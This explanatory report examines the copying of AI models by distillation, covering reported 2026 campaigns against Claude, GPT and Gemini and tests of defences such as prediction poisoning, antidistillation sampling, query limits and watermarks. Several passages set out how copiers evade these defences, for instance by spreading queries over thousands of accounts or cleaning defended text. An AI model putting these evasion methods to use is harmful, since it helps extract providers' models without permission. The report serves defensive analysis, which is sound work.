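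Google DeepMind restricted the use of AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other proteins, DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. When the company opened the AlphaFold Server in 2024, the server's terms allowed only non-commercial use and forbade users to train similar structure predictors on its output. In 2025 the company released AlphaGenome, its model of how DNA changes affect gene activity, as an API for non-commercial research.

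Others built similar models despite the restrictions on AlphaFold 3. Its developers had described the design in a scientific paper, and the experimental structures were public. Wang and colleagues describe three open models, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and Protenix, as reproductions of its architecture. SeedFold's developers compared these models and their own with AlphaFold 3 on FoldBench, a benchmark of structures published after January 2023. The table shows the percentage of successful predictions. SeedFold-Linear is a version of SeedFold with an internal calculation that takes less compute.

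| What the model has to fit together | AlphaFold 3 | Boltz-1 | Chai-1 | Protenix | SeedFold | SeedFold-Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two proteins | 72.9 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 74.1 |
| Antibody and its target | 47.9 | 33.5 | 23.6 | 41.0 | 53.2 | 46.9 |
| Protein and small molecule | 64.9 | 55.0 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 63.1 | 66.5 |
| Protein and RNA | 62.3 | 56.9 | 50.9 | 50.7 | 65.3 | 61.8 |
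| Protein and DNA | 79.2 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 72.6 | 76.0 |

The three reproductions scored below AlphaFold 3 on every row, though Protenix came close on two. One or both versions of SeedFold scored higher than AlphaFold 3 on four of the five rows. Some of these leads are small. SeedFold's antibody lead, for example, amounts to about nine of the benchmark's 172 antibody cases.

SeedFold's training data contained no outputs from AlphaFold 3. Half of the examples came from public experiments, and training on those is retraining rather than copying. The other half were distilled from AlphaFold 2, an older model whose parameters anyone can download. A restriction on AlphaFold 3's outputs could not have prevented either. Licence restrictions did limit what outsiders could publish about AlphaFold 3, since SeedFold's developers note that these kept its detailed results out of one of their comparisons.

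Access to AlphaFold 3 could still have saved work. The AlphaFold 2 predictions in SeedFold's training set cover only single proteins, so they include no examples of proteins bound to DNA, for which AlphaFold 3 still performed better. A copier could have used a limited number of AlphaFold 3 queries for protein-DNA complexes and free sources for everything else.

### When a copier needs the API

A copier gains most from an API when the model's abilities come from something that isn't public, most clearly private data. Terray Therapeutics, the company behind TerraBind, generates more than a billion measurements of molecular binding every quarter. Outsiders can't train on those measurements, so a copier could learn things from the answers of a model trained on them that they could not get elsewhere. But the amount of private data that matters may be small. Rossi and colleagues improved TerraBind's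 predictions of binding strength by 17 per cent after training it further on only six private crystal structures for one protein and three for another. A well-equipped copier interested in one protein might find it easier to make a few measurements than to collect thousands of answers.

An API can also be worth using for the computing power it saves, even when all the data is public. The largest teacher that Amin and colleagues used, JMP-L, took 34,400 hours of processor time to pre-train. Training a student for one molecular complex took 87 hours, on slower processors. The student could do only a tiny part of what the teacher could, but a copier often wants only that part.

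## Distillation campaigns observed against deployed models

SeedFold's developers could download AlphaFold 2 and run it as often as they liked, but anyone outside the owner company who wants to copy Claude, GPT or Gemini has to query the owner's service. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and then the US government, reported that outsiders were copying the companies' models this way on a large scale without permission. Most of the evidence comes from the accusers, and most of the companies they name have denied the accusations or not replied.

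### Millions of exchanges from thousands of accounts

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of training their models on Claude's answers. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. The average is

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 667 exchanges per account.

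Tramèr and colleagues copied Amazon's classifier of handwritten digits with 650 calls, and many honest customers make more than that. A limit of 333 calls per account would have stopped much ordinary work, while a copier could have avoided it by doubling the number of accounts. Calls per account varied between copiers, however, and a limit would have hindered Moonshot more. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, presumably fewer than a thousand, so each made at least 3,400 exchanges on average.

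The reported campaigns grew larger during the year. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic wrote in its letter that it knew of no bigger distillation attack against it, as *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports. If the campaign lasted twelve weeks, each account averaged about 14 exchanges a day.

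A daily limit of 30 calls would hardly have affected such an account. At that limit, one account would take almost 1,000 years to obtain the 10.8 million predictions behind SeedFold, while 24,000 accounts would take 15 days.

Anthropic published a longer report on 10 September. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of an article in The Hacker News, attributes 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, more than nine times Anthropic's February total for three companies.

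OpenAI's figures are much smaller. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that on 24 and 25 July the company saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a pattern of extraction, an average of four prompts per user over two days. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. No usable per-account limit would catch an account that sends two prompts a day, so a provider can find such a campaign only by comparing accounts.

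Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Gemini but does not give the number of accounts involved.

| Reported by | Attributed to | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | Nobody named | Over 100,000 | – | – |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
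| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| Anthropic, September (one operation) | Alibaba | 151 million | – | – |
| OpenAI, September (24–25 July only) | Moonshot, in part | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

The broadest accusation comes from the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI in a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies add StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies that Anthropic had named by June. They allege that the campaigns have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

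### Text, code and reasoning, but no probabilities

According to Anthropic, MiniMax wanted Claude's skill at writing code and using software tools. Moonshot wanted those and data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek also collected step-by-step reasoning. The campaign against Gemini covered many kinds of tasks, and Google thinks it was meant to reproduce the model's reasoning in languages other than English. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract reasoning that the company hides from users.

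Neither Anthropic's February statement nor Google's account mentions token probabilities, and the agencies do not include them when listing what DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and others took. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, explains that developers who distil with permission may have access to the teacher's internal probabilities, whereas unauthorised copiers often have only its outputs. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, goes further, saying that distillation in its original sense, where the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, is impossible through these APIs.

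Copiers may have had no choice but to do without probabilities. Liu and colleagues list Claude and GPT-5 as returning none, so nobody could have collected them from those models by ordinary means. Gemini's API does return some, yet the campaign that Google describes targeted reasoning. This is weak evidence that copiers value reasoning more, because Google does not say whether the same users also saved the probabilities.

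If the attributions are right, several companies thought text alone was worth millions of calls, so a provider cannot expect withholding probabilities to stop large-scale copying. These campaigns offer no way to estimate how many calls probabilities would have saved, because nobody ran the same campaign with access to them.

One of DeepSeek's requests produced something like a numerical output. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Because DeepSeek's access was spread so widely, Lambert doubts that it used the grades in a live training run and suspects it was running a small experiment.

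Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs passed their customers' prompts to Claude and presented the answers as their own. A lab that did this would never run short of realistic inputs, whereas Orekondy and colleagues had only unrelated pictures for copying a medical classifier.

Copying a model is also a recurring expense if its owner keeps improving it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

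### Attribution and denials

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. Its case against MiniMax seems the most detailed, because Anthropic watched that campaign while it was running and compared its timing with MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check this evidence.

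OpenAI gave less detail. It said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity and that the rest might be unrelated. Johnson notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence and declined to add any "for security reasons". The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek in February, in a memo to US lawmakers that also mentioned university laboratories. Google said that it had seen extraction attempts by companies and researchers worldwide, but named none of them. The focus on China in the other reports may partly reflect what their authors were looking for.

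The joint advisory contains dates that cannot all be right. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. This inconsistency is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details, though it does not refute the main accusation.

The White House had made the general charge in a memorandum of 23 April, which CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes. In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot by name of stealing American technology. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts called the accusation political or reckless. They complained that officials had offered no evidence, and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's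 output. The copyright argument is about whether copying is theft, so it would hold even if Moonshot had copied everything officials allege.

Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model was a distilled copy. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, told reporters on 21 July that the improvement came from original changes to the architecture, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote about the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They quote Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

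China's government rejected the charge against Moonshot and said the country's AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). In September, the Chinese news outlet Caixin quoted the commerce ministry as saying the American accusations had no basis in fact or law. China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

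Everyone involved has an interest in how these campaigns are described. Anthropic used its February statement to argue for limits on chip exports to China, and the accused companies have reputations and customers to protect. The counts of exchanges and accounts are probably the most reliable part of the accusations, since a provider can read them from its own logs. The provider has to use judgement to decide which accounts belonged to a campaign, and it mostly infers what a rival did with the answers.

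### How much the copied answers explain

The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the argument is weak because the number of calls is a poor measure of how much they improved the resulting model.

On the day of Anthropic's first statement, Lambert tried to estimate the benefit of the copied exchanges. He regards DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible for a language model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, used 20 billion tokens of example answers for fine-tuning, so the copied text could meaningfully improve a model during fine-tuning.

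He still doubts that distillation was a crucial factor. Researchers often find that training on a particular teacher model's answers unexpectedly makes the student model worse, so learning to use them well takes further research. The best models also need a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the student must generate its own attempts, and another company's answers cannot replace that computation.

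The size of the rest of the training data supports the same conclusion. Huang described K3's training method as making 20 trillion tokens do the work of 40 trillion. On Lambert's assumptions, the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February contain between 34 and 85 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of 20 trillion. So little text could hardly supply a model's general knowledge, though it could teach the model how to work through a programming task. But Moonshot may have collected more by July, and the agencies say that it took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

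A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, mocked that charge by pointing out that Fable 5 came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Two weeks is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but fine-tuning comes last and takes much less time, so the dates do not rule out fine-tuning on Fable's answers. Dean Ball, who leads strategic futures at OpenAI, criticized K3 for being freely downloadable but conceded that distillation could not have produced its performance, 李 reports.

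Lambert wrote before the later figures appeared. Under his assumptions, 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, which would be hard to dismiss as a minor source of data. "Billions of tokens" would be an odd way to describe that many, so either the exchanges were much shorter than he assumed or the agencies counted something else. Measuring how much the copied answers improved K3 or Qwen would require training the same model with and without them, which only the accused companies could do.

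### Scientific predictors

None of these reports names a scientific prediction service as a target. The Frontier Model Forum comes closest, listing mathematical and scientific reasoning among the abilities that copiers seek from general language models. Google warns that a competitor might copy a specialised model, but its example is a model for analysing financial data.

The absence of reported campaigns against narrow predictors is weak evidence that nobody has copied one. Anthropic recognises distillation by its huge volume and repetitive prompts, and copying a narrow predictor may need neither. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, a negligible number for copying a language model, are more than twice as many as Orekondy and colleagues used to copy a classifier of 256 kinds of object. A few thousand calls to a solubility service would look much like a chemist screening a library of compounds,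 and a small provider may have nobody checking its traffic.

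## Tests of countermeasures and their cost to honest users

A provider that cannot tell which users are copying its model can still make its answers less useful for training by rounding them, adding errors or leaving parts out, but honest users then get poorer answers too. Query limits, screening and watermarks can leave the answers mostly intact, but they also have drawbacks. None of these measures is enough alone. Oksuz and colleagues conclude from their review that each protects against only some of the ways information leaks.

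### Rounding and random noise

The Brier score can measure what altered probabilities cost honest users. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. If the event's true probability is p, the expected score is

E[(q − y)²] = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second comes from the error in the stated probability. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 has a mean squared error of 0.1² / 12, so it adds about 0.0008 to the expected score. For compounds with probabilities near 0.7, where the expected score is 0.21 without rounding, this raises the score by 0.4 per cent.

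Rounding does far more damage to estimates of rare risks, because it turns both 0.001 and 0.04 into 0. Suppose a service predicts the chance that a drug will damage a patient's liver. Among 10,000 patients, a drug with a probability of 0.001 would harm about 10 and one with a probability of 0.04 about 400, but the service would report 0 for both. The Brier score would barely change, since stating 0 instead of 0.04 adds only 0.0016. The logarithmic score, another common measure, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it becomes infinite the first time a drug with a stated risk of 0 harms someone. If a guardrail like the one Bengio and colleagues propose blocked every action with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm, it would let the more dangerous drug through.

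Rounding to one significant figure would leave both 0.001 and 0.04 unchanged, but it would give someone copying the model more detail about rare events. The provider could instead return the average frequency for each range, such as 0.02 for everything below 0.05. Those answers would be calibrated, but they would not distinguish the drug at 0.001 from the one at 0.04.

Random noise breaks calibration across the whole scale. Suppose a calibrated service predicts whether compounds will dissolve. Its probabilities average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the provider adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest answers are then high partly because of the noise. The original probabilities account for only 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 80 per cent, of the variance in the answers, so compounds given 0.90 dissolve about 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 82 per cent of the time.

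When a countermeasure adds random errors to the returned probabilities, the accuracy that honest users lose determines how much information the copier loses. If the average squared error is m, each answer adds m to the expected Brier score. The answer then gives the copier as much information about the model's original probability p as p(1 − p) / m sampled yes-or-no replies. The table gives both figures for p = 0.7.

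| Change to the answer | Added to the expected Brier score | Sampled replies that one answer is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 0.01 | 0.000008 | 25,000 |
| Rounding to 0.1 | 0.0008 | 250 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.05 | 0.0025 | 84 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.01 | 21 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.2 | 0.04 | 5 |

To make an answer only as useful to a copier as one sampled reply, the provider would have to double the expected score, from 0.21 to 0.42. Errors small enough for honest users to accept therefore leave a copier with most of the benefit. This fits the finding that rounding to two decimals barely affected copies of image classifiers. Adding noise to explanations may not help much either. Oksuz and colleagues report that in a study by Yan and colleagues, simple changes to the explanations altered the attack's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

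### Errors aimed at the student

Random errors largely cancel when a copier trains a student model on many answers. Prediction poisoning instead adds errors chosen to mislead the student consistently. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, who had earlier copied image classifiers with public photographs, proposed the method in 2019. For each query, the provider estimates how the student would adjust its parameters after training on the true probabilities. It then searches within a set distance of those probabilities for altered ones that would push the student in as different a direction as possible. The provider doesn't have the student model, so it uses a stand-in. A stricter version also keeps the most likely answer unchanged.

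The three researchers reported that poisoning multiplied the copies' error rates by up to 85. That is possible only if the undefended copy was wrong less than 1.2 per cent of the time, so the figure cannot apply to harder tasks. If poisoning leaves the most likely answer unchanged, the copier still has correct labels to train on, and in many experiments labels alone were enough to make a useful copy.

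Poisoning is much more limited on yes-or-no questions. If a service gives the best of six solvents a probability of 0.5, the provider can redistribute the other 0.5 among the remaining five. With only two outcomes, it can only raise or lower one number, and a "yes" probability of 0.70 has to stay above 0.5 for the label to remain "yes". Any such change also damages calibration, which is a large part of what users want from a probabilistic predictor.

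For language models that return only text, the provider can change how the model chooses its words. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes the model less likely to write tokens that would help a student learn. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, express the principle as

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(−λv),

where v is an estimate of how much a piece of text would help a student and λ sets the strength of the defence. For example, suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and only the likelier one is useful, with v = 1. With λ = 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.48 and 0.52, so the model now slightly prefers the less useful token. The provider estimates v with a stand-in student, which makes the method slow.

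Allouah and colleagues tested this defence and one of their own that needs less computation. Theirs, called product of experts, mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a small model, which moves the reply towards what the small model might have written. They trained two students on the same text, from GSM8K or from MATH, a harder set of problems. The passive student gave every answer equal weight, while the adaptive student gave more weight to the answers that seemed most useful.

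| Problems and defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, product of experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

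On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's accuracy by 23 percentage points but the adaptive student's by only 5. It also lowered accuracy for honest users by 5 points and made them wait almost three times as long. The adaptive student made no extra queries, so a copier with more resources could probably recover more of the lost accuracy.

The defence also made the reasoning harder for people to check. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rate whether each step was identifiable, relevant and checkable, and compared 30 of its ratings with a person's. Text from antidistillation sampling received fewer high scores than text from product of experts, which stayed closer to the undefended teacher's. This is a serious drawback for a scientific predictor, because its users read explanations to learn.

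Libon and colleagues show that the measured effectiveness of antidistillation sampling depends on what the tester assumes about the copier. In the original evaluation, the copier asks each question once and trains on every answer. The defence then reduced the student's accuracy by about 40 per cent and the teacher's by 20 per cent. At the stronger settings, the student did worse than a model with no teacher, which would make the teacher's text worthless to a copier.

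Libon and colleagues repeated the test with 5,231 GSM8K problems and a slightly more capable copier. Simple cleaning of the collected text, which requires no queries, made it useful for training again at all five defence settings. When the copier could make at least twice as many queries as there were problems, the student recovered almost all the lost accuracy at the three mildest settings. Letting the copier dictate how each reply began added about 5 percentage points at every query budget and, with enough queries, left the defence with almost no effect at any setting.

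Libon and colleagues also consider what query budget a tester should assume. The defence makes the teacher wrong more often, so honest users who need a correct answer have to repeat some questions. Any limit that allows for these repeats gives a copier the same allowance, so a stronger defence obliges the provider to give the copier more queries. Interpolating between their results, they estimate that at the stronger settings this allowance is enough for a nearly complete recovery.

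In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) change the style of a model's reasoning only for users whom the provider suspects of copying the model. The provider adjusts the model's internal activity so that it reasons informally, digresses, follows a wrong path before correcting itself, or uses dense jargon. The final answers remain mostly correct. On two sets of mathematics problems, the change in style reduced the accuracy of student models by about 6 to 12 per cent, with little extra computation.

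Rewriting the text with an older paraphrasing program did not remove the effect, but rewriting it with a capable language model largely did. The defence also relies on an accurate detector, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume but do not test. If the detector wrongly flagged an honest scientist, the scientist would receive confusing explanations without knowing why. When half of the responses or fewer were altered, student models did about as well as with none altered, and their performance fell markedly only when three-quarters were altered. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions, and the defence cannot be applied to a bare probability such as 0.70 because it has no style to change.

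### Query limits and computational puzzles

A limit of 1,000 queries a day allows 365,000 a year. The table compares this with the query counts from some of the experiments, including the budgets of 1,000 and 2.5 million that Oksuz and colleagues list.

| Copy | Queries | Time with one account | Accounts needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income predictor, from counterfactuals (Aïvodji and colleagues) | 1,000 | 1 day | 1 |
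| Small mathematics model, from written solutions (Nie and colleagues) | 2,000 | 2 days | 1 |
| Image classifier, from full probabilities (Orekondy and colleagues) | 60,000 | 60 days | 2 |
| Image classifier, from gradients, without real images (*MEGEX*) | 2.5 million | 6.8 years | 84 |

The limit would stop only the copier without real images, and only if it had few accounts. A copier that split 2.5 million queries among 24,000 accounts, the number Anthropic reported in February, would send only about 104 from each.

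A much lower limit would hinder copiers more, but it would also delay ordinary research. At 20 queries a day, the 1,000-query copy would take 50 days and the 60,000-query copy more than eight years. A chemist would need 250 days to screen 5,000 compounds.

Query limits delay copying for longer when the API returns less detailed answers. Under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, copying one of Tramèr and colleagues' softmax regressions would take less than a day from probabilities and 26 days from labels. A provider that returns full probabilities therefore needs a limit about 100 times stricter to cause the same delay.

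Shared accounts make it hard to decide whose queries to count. A university laboratory may have 50 people sharing one account, and a limit meant for one person would stop most of them. If the provider raises the limit for institutions, someone copying the model has a reason to pose as an institution or buy access from a member of one. Resellers cause a similar problem because they pass on queries from many customers. Libon and colleagues mention OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek sent queries through third-party services to avoid detection.

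In 2022, Dziedzic and colleagues proposed requiring a user's computer to solve a puzzle before the user can read an answer. The puzzles get harder as the user's queries reveal more about the model, which the provider measures with methods from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much outputs reveal about data. In their experiments, the puzzles increased the computing effort of copying a model up to 100-fold and at most doubled that of ordinary use. The method does not change the answers, so calibration and estimates of rare risks do not suffer.

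The puzzles are a weaker barrier to anyone who can buy computing power. If each answer takes a copier 100 seconds of processor time, a copy that needs 2.5 million queries takes almost eight years on one processor but about three days on 1,000 processors. A copy that needs 1,000 queries takes only about 28 hours on one processor.

Some scientists might also face the hard puzzles meant for people copying the model. The method measures leakage by training several models on separate parts of the data and checking how far they agree, and it treats a query as more revealing if they disagree on it. This disagreement is close to epistemic uncertainty, so a chemist exploring an unfamiliar family of compounds could face much harder puzzles than one checking common solvents.

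### Screening for attempts to extract reasoning

Screening systems try to recognise and refuse a copier's requests while leaving other answers unchanged. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported large improvements in late 2026, but their figures are for hidden reasoning, not probabilities.

On 12 October Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, specifies that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, adds that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and reported that the system's false positives were below 0.1 per cent.

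A fall of this size would matter a great deal to someone copying a general language model. It would leave between 1.5 and 15 million of the 151 million exchanges in the largest operation Anthropic has reported, which is still more than any classifier copy made from real photographs or text required. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the figure would exclude any copier who had found a way to look like an ordinary customer.

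The false-positive rate is low, but heavy users would still notice it. If it applies to individual requests, a laboratory that sends 1,000 a day could have up to one wrongly blocked each day. The rate could be higher for scientists who send long series of similar queries, because repetition is one of the signs of distillation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that customers may have to pay for blocked requests.

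In OpenAI's own tests, attacks succeeded on average 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). O'Shei explains that the tests covered attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts. The service now scans the instructions that the model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning, and drops stored reasoning if the user edits an earlier message.

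The improvement means that a copier gets less reasoning from the same number of queries. If each attempt has the same chance of success, collecting 2,000 pieces of reasoning would take about 3,700 attempts at the older rate and a million at the newer one. An unusual number of attempts also gives the provider more to detect, and OpenAI says it combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. Because these are internal tests, they show how well the model resists the attacks OpenAI tried, and outsiders may find others.

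This kind of screening works because the customer asks for an answer and the provider can hide how the model reached it. A solubility service could hide a written derivation, but not the probability, because that is what the customer asked for. A single request for a probability also contains nothing for the screening system to detect, so the service would have to judge the pattern of queries instead. Neither company's figures show how well that works for a scientific predictor.

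### Watermarks in a student's outputs

A watermark may let a model's owner recognise a copy, though it does not prevent copying. In *GenoTrace*, Yang and Liu (2026) tested a watermark for models that generate DNA sequences. For each token the teacher writes, a secret key and the previous token determine which quarter of the vocabulary is "green", and the teacher favours green tokens. A student trained on the sequences learns a trace of this preference. GenoTrace varies the watermark's strength with the structure of codons, the three-letter units of DNA that encode amino acids.

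To test a student's output, the owner counts the green tokens, G, among T tokens and computes

z = (G − 0.25T) / √(0.1875T).

An unmarked model should produce about 100 green tokens in a sequence of 400. The test flags a sequence if z is above 2.326, which here means at least 121 green tokens. In theory, only 1 per cent of unmarked sequences should reach that count by chance.

Yang and Liu trained a student with 100 million parameters on 2,000 examples from a teacher five times as large, after replacing a quarter of the examples with real DNA. The watermark test flagged 94.5 per cent of the student's outputs. After edits by someone who knew the secret key, it still flagged 49.0 per cent, compared with none for a plain watermark. That comparison used only one training run of the plain version. The watermark did not reliably carry over to models that divide DNA into tokens differently.

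In experiments with data from five organisms, the test for a plain watermark flagged 7.5 to 10.7 per cent of outputs from unmarked models, compared with the 1 per cent that theory predicts. It also flagged 89 to 95 per cent of the marked students' outputs, so a large sample could still distinguish the two groups. But an owner who relied on a few sequences, or on the nominal 1 per cent, could easily accuse an innocent developer. The false-alarm rate was only 1.0 per cent in a separate experiment. Because the rate varies, owners would have to measure it on models and data like the ones in dispute.

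The watermark also reduced the quality of the teacher's output. Stretches that could encode a protein covered 54 per cent of the unmarked sequences but only 17 per cent of those with the strongest watermark. With a milder watermark they covered 37 per cent, but the test flagged only 8 per cent of these outputs after edits made with the key. The watermark that is hardest to remove is therefore also the most harmful to biologists who want realistic DNA.

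A solubility probability leaves almost no room for a watermark, unlike a long DNA sequence, where the teacher model has hundreds of choices in which to hide one. Rounding the probability removes changes to its last digits, and larger changes spoil the prediction. Even a good watermark helps only if the owner can obtain outputs from the copy, and someone who keeps the copy private will never publish them.

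### Different answers for different users

Hiding explanations harms honest users in ways that accuracy scores do not measure. O'Shei objects that users pay for a model's reasoning and need it to trace what happens in complex automated work, where the reasoning is often the first sign that something is going wrong. Similarly, a chemist needs an explanation to check whether a prediction of poor solubility rests on a sound mechanism or a mistaken melting point, and an uncertainty decomposition to tell whether another measurement would help.

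A provider can reduce these drawbacks for honest users by giving different users different answers. Toby Shevlane described the general approach, called structured access, in 2022. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and controls how people interact with it, so they can use its safe abilities but cannot modify or reverse-engineer it. For a scientific predictor, the provider might offer three levels of access.

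| Level | What users receive | Cost to honest users | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Labels or rounded probabilities, with a query limit | No precise estimates of rare risks and few explanations | Approximate copies made through many accounts |
| Vetted users | Full probabilities, uncertainty decompositions and explanations | Delay, loss of privacy, and exclusion of people who cannot prove their credentials | A dishonest user or a stolen account |
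| Controlled environment | Full outputs for analysis on the provider's computers, with only approved results leaving | Slower work and less freedom to choose tools | Approved results that contain too much detail |

Vetting makes query limits more effective. An attacker can easily open 84 ordinary accounts, but would find it much harder to recruit 84 qualified scientists willing to open accounts in their own names. Vetting also gives the provider someone to hold responsible if a copy of the model appears. But small laboratories, independent researchers and scientists in some countries may find it hard to qualify, whatever their intentions.

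The public level could include a small allowance of detailed answers. A chemist might screen 5,000 compounds with labels and then request full probabilities and explanations for the 20 most promising. At 20 detailed answers a day, one account could collect 7,300 in a year. That is more than enough to copy a logistic regression with 50 inputs, so the allowance suits only models that are much harder to copy.

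In a controlled environment, users can work with detailed answers without exporting most of them. Suppose a chemist's program runs on the provider's computers, uses full probabilities for 100,000 compounds to choose the ten best, and can export only the list of those ten. The chemist still benefits from the precise probabilities, because they determine which compounds are chosen. There are about 2^144 possible lists, so the exported list reveals at most about 144 bits of information about the model. Exporting all the probabilities to two decimals could reveal up to about 670,000 bits.

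This protection depends on what the provider approves for export. A chart, a table of averages or a small trained model could each contain far more than 144 bits, and small exports add up if a user runs many analyses. Checking the exports takes time and requires someone who knows the science well enough to recognise an unusual request. Users also have to show the provider their methods and sometimes their unpublished compounds, which a company developing a new drug may refuse to do.
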